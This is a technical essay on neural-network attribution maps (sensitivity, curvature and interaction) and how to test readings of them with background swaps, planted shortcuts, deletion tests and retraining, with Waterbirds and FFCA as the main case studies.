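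DistilBERT's score for "not bad" is harder to attribute to the softmax. Two words that each lowered the log-odds would get a negative interaction wherever p was above one half, and p was 0.98 for this sentence, though Integrated Hessians also counts points between the baseline and the input, where p may have been lower. The softmax argument therefore mostly supports Janizek and colleagues' conclusion, because it suggests that the convolutional network was adding up words. It does not show that the architecture was responsible, since only DistilBERT was pre-trained.

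In another of their examples, the phrase "painfully funny", DistilBERT gave "painfully" a negative score on its own and a large positive interaction with "funny". A map of absolute values would show that both words are important and that they interact, but not that the interaction has the opposite sign to the score for "painfully".

### All three weak on a feature that matters

When the output has saturated, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2, all three measures are close to zero even if removing the feature would change the output a great deal. Smoothing can reveal some of this effect. Replacing the ReLU with a Softplus (β = 1) gives a slope of 0.27 and a curvature of −0.20 at x = 2. With β = 10, they are 0.00005 and −0.0005, which would be too small to see on any map.

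FFCA classifies a feature with four low scores as a "Noise Candidate", which makes it a candidate for removal. That was right for the applicant's ID number in the loan data, which had an Impact of 0.13 and a permutation importance of 0.0001. It would be wrong for the XOR network of Janizek and colleagues. That network is flat at every possible input, so averaging over the dataset doesn't help, and both features would be classified as noise although together they completely determine the output. Permutation importance would reveal the mistake.

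A change after removal can have causes other than saturation. Painting part of a photograph black adds edges and a dark shape, and the network may react to those instead of the missing content.

### Interactions and correlated features

Methods that use no derivatives can also disagree. *GRANITE* examines methods such as SHAP and partial dependence, which estimate a feature's effect by replacing the values of other features. Once the methods explain the same thing, it attributes any remaining disagreement to two differences between them. They differ in whether a feature's score leaves out its interactions with other features, includes a share of them or includes them in full. They also differ in whether the replacement values respect the correlations between features.

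The paper's toy model is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ has a normal distribution with mean 0, and X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ equals X₃ plus normal noise, so X₃ and X₄ are correlated.

For X₁, a method that leaves out interactions gives a score of 0, because the effect is positive in half the rows and negative in the other half. A method that counts the whole interaction gives 3x₁x₂. The Shapley value is in between, at 1.5x₁x₂. If the analyst looks only at rows where X₂ is 1, the interaction becomes a linear effect of X₁, and every method gives 3x₁. In the other rows, every method gives −3x₁.

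For X₄, a method that ignores correlations gives 2x₄. X₃ is likely to be 1 when X₄ is high, so a method that accounts for correlations adds the expected value of X₃ given x₄, which is tanh(x₄). The model has no interaction involving X₄, so the disagreement comes from the data. Splitting the rows by X₃ removes the disagreement.

*GRANITE* automates this splitting by using a decision tree to find regions where two methods agree. In hourly bicycle rental data, whether a day is a working day affects the predictions only through interactions. Splitting on this feature separates the rush-hour peaks of working days from the afternoon peak of other days. For a neural network, one level of splits reduced the disagreement due to interactions to 26% of its original size and the disagreement due to correlations to 37%. Three levels reduced them to 3% and 11%, respectively. The approach works best when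 effects change abruptly. If an interaction varies smoothly, the tree may need so many regions that the explanation is no longer simple.

These results don't directly apply to maps of slopes and second derivatives. In the toy model, the slope in X₁ is 3x₂, which is either 3 or −3, and the interaction with X₂ is always 3. If the signed slopes were averaged over the data, X₁ would show weak sensitivity but strong interaction, whereas averaging absolute slopes would make both scores strong. The slope in X₄ is 2 in every row, however strongly X₄ correlates with X₃, because a derivative holds the other features fixed.

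Correlation causes a different problem for derivatives. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The functions x₁² and x₁x₂ then give identical predictions on every row, so the data can't determine which one a network learns. At (1, 1), x₁² has slopes of 2 and 0, a curvature of 2 and no interaction. The function x₁x₂ has slopes of 1 and 1, no curvature and an interaction of 1. Whether the effect appears on the curvature map or the interaction map depends on which function training happens to produce.

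This may have happened in one of FFCA's experiments on real data, also about bicycle rentals. Najafi and colleagues report a strong interaction, which they expected, between the temperature and the "feels-like" temperature, two nearly identical inputs. One input may change the effect of the other, or the demand for bicycles may have a curved relationship with temperature that the network spread over both inputs.

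### Curvature and adversarial attacks

It is tempting to treat a curvature map as a map of where an image is vulnerable to adversarial attack. There is some theory behind the idea. A network with a small gradient at an image looks robust, but if the function bends sharply, the gradient may be steep a short distance away. Srinivas and colleagues describe this as a form of gradient masking, in which a model is robust only very close to the original image. For a small change ε, they derive an approximate bound on the change in the loss f:

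|f(x + ε) − f(x)| ≲ ‖ε‖ ‖g‖ (1 + ‖ε‖C)

Here ‖ε‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the change and the gradient, and C is the normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. The same paper shows that C limits how quickly the gradient can change, so low-curvature networks should have more stable sensitivity maps. In its experiments, low-curvature networks had gradients about ten times as stable under random noise.

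The evidence on attacks is less favourable to curvature. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. All five networks were about 77% accurate on unaltered images.

| Training | Average gradient size | Average normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack, length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
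| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
| Training on attacked images | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

Reducing the curvature almost fourfold while leaving the gradient large gained only 1.6 percentage points. Penalising the gradient gained 22 points, and adding the curvature penalty gained another 4.6. Curvature seems to matter mainly once the gradient is small, which fits SmoothHess's small benefit to attacks on CIFAR-10.

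Srinivas and colleagues' upper bound shows that small slopes and low curvature together are enough to keep the loss stable. It can't establish their claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness, because a network could be stable without meeting these conditions. The bound is also very loose. With the standard network's averages, it allows the loss to rise by about 217, which would correspond to a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁴ for the correct class.

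These results also don't carry over directly to a curvature map, because C describes the direction in which the function bends most, while the map shows only the bending along each pixel separately. For example, the function 4cd bends when c and d change together, but its curvature map is blank.

More curvature can sometimes make a network more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on attacked images while varying how sharply their activation functions bend. Accuracy under attack was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, which for Softplus means a β of 16 to 40. On CIFAR-10, a Softplus network with a maximum of 7 was 54.6% accurate under attack, compared with 51.4% for ReLU.

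Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The maximum second derivative also can't fully explain the scores. ELU, another activation function, has a maximum of 1.0 and GELU has 0.8, yet ELU scored 43.1% and GELU 51.7%. They explain the best range through the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, which they measured on networks trained without attacks. This differs from the input Hessian, so their result doesn't support reading bright pixels as weak points. Their range also isn't a guide to choosing β for a curvature map of an already trained ReLU network.

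### Different models, same prediction

All of these patterns describe one trained model, and another model with the same predictions may show different patterns. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP scores for four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models predicted the same label. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs of models, 35% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5.

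The differences can affect what an auditor finds. A tree-based model and a logistic regression predicted the same income category for each of 200 people. The tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor would therefore see the use of sex in only one of the two explanations.

The paper attributes the difference to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models can't. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, regardless of the other features' values. The log-odds of a logistic regression likewise have no curvature or interactions, so blank second-order derivative maps result from the choice of model and give no information about the data.

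The models were only approximately equal in accuracy, with logistic regression averaging 79% and the tree-based models about 82%. Models that agree on a label can also assign it widely different probabilities. The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. Using LIME reduced it from 0.26 to 0.08 on five of the datasets.

The paper presents one controlled experiment as its central result. Two models trained with XGBoost, a tree-based method, agreed perfectly despite different random seeds, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default. If the experiment kept the default settings, changing the seed would have produced the same model twice, and the perfect agreement would show nothing about tree-based models in general.

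The most relevant result for comparing maps is that pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55, with 34% of their comparisons below 0.5. The paper's suggested explanation is that training runs settle on different solutions with similar predictions. Derivatives could differ even more than SHAP scores. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the functions x and x² are equal at both possible inputs, but at x = 1 their slopes are 1 and 2 and their curvatures are 0 and 2. A sensitivity map from one training run and a curvature map from another can therefore diverge even if both maps are correct and the two networks always make the same predictions.

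## Testing a reading by changing the input or retraining the model

Even if the sensitivity, curvature and interaction maps of a bird photograph are all bright on the lake behind the bird, they don't show that the network relies on the lake. That depends on what the network would do if the lake were something else, which maps of the unchanged photograph don't test. Testing it requires changing the photograph, or retraining the network on changed data, and looking at the output.

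### When maps and behaviour come apart

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group trained on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second on images with the watermark on half of each, and the third on images without it. The watermark misled only the first group, whose chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group stayed at 0.89 on both kinds of data.

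The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance per pixel, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that score. Whether the watermark had predicted the class during training or been balanced across classes explained 2% to 3%. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

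Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients or any second-order map, so their result is limited evidence about the maps discussed here. When they inverted the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, several methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more. Much of the effect may therefore come from multiplying slopes by pixel values, which a sensitivity map does not do. Even so, a watermark that appears bright in a map is weak evidence of a shortcut unless it appears darker in the map of a network that ignores it.

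Maps can also improve while the model's behaviour stays much the same. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in small images of clothing, such as a coloured corner square or a background that matched the label, and added training penalties that push the sensitivity map towards the object. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images with the shortcut scrambled. Training on extra images that showed only the object improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and changed the maps less.

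Adding a curvature map would not obviously have exposed the problem, because it depends on many of the same weights as the sensitivity map.

### The Waterbirds experiment in FFCA

The bird photographs in FFCA come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a network can classify most of the images by background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and 184 show a landbird on water. Accuracy on these two groups shows whether a network relies on the bird or the background.

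Najafi and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on this data for 20 epochs. At intervals they averaged its sensitivity maps over images and divided the sensitivity in a central crop by that in the periphery. They also measured how far the averaged map's centre of mass lay from the image's centre.

| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Minority accuracy | Central-to-peripheral ratio | Centre-of-mass distance |
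|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.212 | 1.154 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.322 | 0.702 | 3.41 |
| 9 | 0.656 | 0.299 | 0.403 | 4.27 |
| 15 | 0.643 | 0.299 | 0.388 | 4.93 |
| 20 | 0.649 | 0.302 | 0.356 | 4.77 |

They took the falling ratio to mean that the model's attention was shifting from the bird to the background, and flagged epoch 9 as the point where the model began to rely mainly on the background.

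The network probably did rely on the background, but the best evidence for this is its accuracy on the minority photographs, where the bird and the background indicate different answers. Every mistake on these photographs matches the background, and at the end of training the network got about 70% of them wrong.

The ratio adds little to this. It halved between epochs 5 and 20, while minority accuracy fell only from 0.322 to 0.302. Minority accuracy was lowest at epoch 1, when the map was most central. Najafi and colleagues write that the drift correlates directly with failure on the minority groups, but over the five rows the correlation between the ratio and minority accuracy is −0.80, the wrong sign for that claim. Without the first row the correlation is 0.97, so five rows are too few to support a claim in either direction.

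The ratio is also hard to interpret as a measure of sensitivity to the bird. A central crop contains some background and can miss part of the bird, and Sagawa and colleagues had pixel-level masks that would have made the crop unnecessary. FFCA doesn't specify the size of the crop or whether the ratio compares totals or averages. If it compares totals and the crop is half as wide and half as high as the image, an even map scores 0.33, close to the final 0.356. If it compares averages, the model ended up almost three times as sensitive to peripheral pixels as to central ones. The centre of mass doesn't show whether sensitivity is concentrated in the centre, because a map that is bright all round the frame also has its centre of mass in the middle.

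The FFCA network never got above about 68% accuracy in the reported epochs, while a classifier that always answers "landbird" would score about 78% on the standard validation set, according to the group counts in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the dataset. The minority groups make up half of that validation set, so a pooled minority accuracy of 0.322 would cap overall accuracy at 0.661, which is below the reported 0.681. Najafi and colleagues must have used a different split or averaged the groups in another way, but they don't say which. An ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 tested by Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, so shortcuts matter in competent networks too, but the FFCA network may not be representative of them.

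All the map-based entries in the table use the first-order map. FFCA names an index based on the curvature map, the CCI, but never defines it or reports a value. The argument that second-order maps strengthen the evidence therefore rests on three heatmaps looking alike.

### Swapping birds and backgrounds

Najafi and colleagues suggest that a future disagreement between maps could separate direct reliance on the background from reliance that depends on the bird. There is a more direct way to separate them. Put a waterbird and a landbird on a water background and a land background, and record the waterbird logit for all four combinations. Here are two hypothetical networks:

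| Network and bird | On water | On land | Effect of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, waterbird | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Network A, landbird | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Network B, waterbird | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Network B, landbird | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of water:

interaction = f(waterbird, water) − f(waterbird, land) − f(landbird, water) + f(landbird, land)

For network A this is 6 − 2 − 3 + (−1) = 0. Water adds 4 to the logit whichever bird is in front of it, so the reliance is direct. For network B it is 6 − 1 − 0 + (−1) = 4, so water raises the logit much more when the bird is a waterbird. The Shapley interaction index averages this same formula over contexts, and here the bird and the background are the only two features.

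The distinction affects how the networks classify a landbird on water. If the landbird logit is 0 for every image, network A classifies this bird as a waterbird, while network B gives the two classes equal logits. Both networks classify a waterbird on land correctly.

The choice of output matters as much here as it does for a map. With the landbird logit at 0, network A has no interaction in its logit but an interaction of −0.57 in its probability, because the probability is already close to 1 before the second cue is added. In a real two-class network, the difference between the two logits is the safest choice, since adding the same amount to both logits can't change the prediction.

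The test needs many birds and many backgrounds, because one set of four images is weak evidence. The spread of the interactions matters as well as the mean, because interactions of 4 and −4 in different birds average to zero. Error bars should come from resampling whole birds and whole backgrounds, because composites that share a bird are not independent. The test also needs a control that replaces one lake with another. If that moves the logit as much as replacing the lake with a forest, the network is reacting to the particular scene or to the pasting rather than to water in general.

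Waterbirds suits this test unusually well because its images are already composites of a bird pasted onto a background. With ordinary photographs, someone first has to cut out the bird and fill the hole. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small detector to separate the bird from its background, using 287 roughly labelled images. They used the resulting composites for training rather than testing, and found that masks did little harm when they took in too much background but a lot when they missed parts of the bird. Missing parts of the bird would also spoil a swap test, because those parts would remain in the background.

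### Why the swap need not match a local derivative

Swapping a background changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, while a derivative describes what happens next to one photograph. Let s run from 0 for the landbird to 1 for the waterbird, and t from 0 for land to 1 for water, with blended images in between. Consider two functions:

f₁ = −1 + 2s + t + 4st

f₂ = −1 + 2s + t + 4 max(0, s + t − 1)

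Both f₁ and f₂ produce the logits of network B, so both have a swap interaction of 4. At the photograph of a waterbird on water, where s = t = 1, the mixed second derivative of f₁ is 4. That of f₂ is 0, because its interaction comes entirely from a kink halfway across the square. Replacing the ReLU with a Softplus (β = 10) raises the derivative of f₂ there only to 0.002. The two networks therefore respond identically to every swap but have different interaction maps.

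The swap, like the Shapley interaction index, depends on all four corners of the square, not just one, so the mismatch can also go the other way. Adding 20s(1 − s)t(1 − t) to either function changes none of the four logits but adds 20 to the mixed derivative at the photograph. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they explain that H-Sets doesn't score interactions with the Hessian because it can miss them where the output has saturated.

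The scores in an interaction map also do not show which pixels interact, so the lake can be bright on the map even if the bird is not involved.

When the swap and the Hessian disagree, the swap better predicts how the network will respond to a new combination of bird and background. The Hessian is still the right measure for small edits to the original photograph.

### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the data and check whether the attribution map highlights it. Mehrotra and colleagues do this in the supplement to H-Sets with DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a fixed patch that correlates with the label. They worried that the image segmenter in H-Sets might steer the map towards meaningful objects and hide a meaningless shortcut. In the one figure they show, H-Sets highlights the patch, so the segmenter does not always hide such shortcuts.

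The check doesn't establish much more than that. It includes no numbers, no measurement of how far the classifier used the patch, and no second network for which the patch was uninformative. The lack of a second network is a serious omission after the watermark experiment. The supplement also says that the attribution scores come "strictly from second-order derivatives", but in the paper itself H-Sets takes both its scores and its starting pixels from first derivatives. A first-order map may therefore have already highlighted the patch.

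A check that plants a feature in the training images is more convincing if it compares test images with and without that feature. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the corner of every automobile image in the training set. The peak of the saliency map lands on the square in 96% of test images that have it, and still lands in that corner in 56% of those that don't. A conspicuous edge can't explain the second figure, because those images don't contain the square.

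FFCA adds two bad features to the California Housing data. The "spurious" feature tracks house prices in the training set but is random noise in the validation set. With it, the network explains 97.4% of the variance in training but has an R² of −1.595 in validation, far worse than predicting the average price for every house. The "leaky" feature is a noisy copy of the price in both sets, and with it the network has an R² of 0.996 in both.

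Average Volatility spikes early and then falls in both the leaky and spurious cases, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them. Najafi and colleagues acknowledge this and use the validation score to separate the two. They also cite the final signatures, where the leaky feature has an overwhelming Impact and the spurious one counts as a "Volatile Specialist". These are single runs, though, and the validation score had already revealed the spurious feature without any derivatives.

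Their explanation of the spurious feature's spike is also doubtful. They attribute it to a conflict between the training and validation data, but the network never learns from the validation data, so such a conflict can't affect its weights.

The leaky feature is the harder case because the validation score looks excellent. It has a large Impact, but so would a legitimate feature that predicts the price very well. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the feature would be available when someone needs a prediction. This depends on how the data were collected, which an attribution map doesn't show.

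### Deletion tests

A high score on ROAD, the deletion test used to evaluate H-Sets, shows that an attribution map gives high ranks to the pixels whose removal changes the network's output. The score is therefore useful for choosing between two maps of the same network.

The score doesn't measure whether the network should react to the pixels a map ranks highest. If a network depends on a corner square, an accurate map will rank the square first and score well. Dembinsky and colleagues found that a related deletion score can also fall when a network starts relying more on the object. When 95% of backgrounds matched the label, training on object-only images made a ResNet-18 more accurate on scrambled backgrounds and more reliant on the object, but the deletion score fell for all six attribution methods they tried.

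Removing a patch of lake and filling it from the neighbouring pixels produces more lake, so ROAD could easily understate a network's reliance on water. A constant fill avoids that but creates images unlike anything in the training set. Schlegel and Hänsch also point out that a constant fill can be meaningful in radar images, where pixel values have a physical interpretation.

The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD, found that the masks alone carried almost as much information about the class as the edited images did. A network retrained on images with a constant fill can predict the class from the outline of the filled region. ROAD's noisy filling is meant to make that outline harder to detect.

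A more basic difficulty in comparing sensitivity with curvature is that deletion tests favour measures of contribution, as the benchmark for Integrated Hessians does. A correct curvature map can therefore score badly.

### Retraining

Retraining shows more about what information the data contains than about what the original network used. If accuracy collapses in Remove and Retrain, the benchmark mentioned earlier, the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the original network may still have depended on those pixels. For example, a network trained on Waterbirds without the backgrounds would have to learn the birds, and might do well even though the original network had ignored them.

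Breaking the correlation is more informative about a suspected shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without any minority examples, and it reached 68.4% accuracy overall and 33.4% on the worst group. When they pasted the training birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, overall accuracy rose to 95.1% and worst-group accuracy to about 92%. The network could evidently learn to recognize the birds, but the link between bird and background in the original training data had largely prevented it.

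I wouldn't credit the whole gain to swapping, because the method also resizes, moves and rotates the birds. But more augmentation doesn't always help, since a standard package of heavy augmentation without swapping lowered the worst-group accuracy to 15.9%. The retrained network is also a different model from the one that produced the original maps, so its success doesn't show which pixels the original network used in a given photograph.

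### Randomised networks

Randomising the weights, as described earlier, can show that an attribution map doesn't depend on what the network learned. But passing this test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a trained network differs from a random one in nearly every respect.

FFCA includes a similar check with the opposite purpose. Najafi and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network's weights and found that its feature signatures still correlated above 0.99 with the originals, which they take as proof of robustness. That is reasonable if the network's predictions also barely changed, but they don't report the predictions. If the noise had ruined the predictions, the same correlation would be a bad sign.

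A better control for a suspected shortcut is a network with the same architecture, trained on the same birds with randomly assigned backgrounds. Apart from random variation in training, the two networks then differ mainly in whether the background predicted the label. If both networks' maps are equally bright on the lake, the brightness is not evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues used this design for their watermarks, and a comparison with a random-weight network could not have shown the same thing.

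### An order of work

Most of these tests take much less computation than a full Hessian, so it makes sense to run those before computing second-order maps.

1. Write down what the reading predicts, for example that replacing water with land will lower the waterbird logit by more for waterbirds than for landbirds.
2. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background, and compare it with always giving the commonest answer.
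3. Run the two-by-two swap on held-out images, with lake-for-lake and forest-for-forest swaps as controls.
4. If the swap shows an effect, compute the maps to find where in the background it might come from. Compare them with maps from a network trained on randomly assigned backgrounds.
5. Edit the regions that the maps point to, using realistic replacements, and check that the output changes as predicted.
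6. If the shortcut needs fixing, retrain with swapped backgrounds and repeat the two-by-two test on the new network. A better-looking map is not enough.
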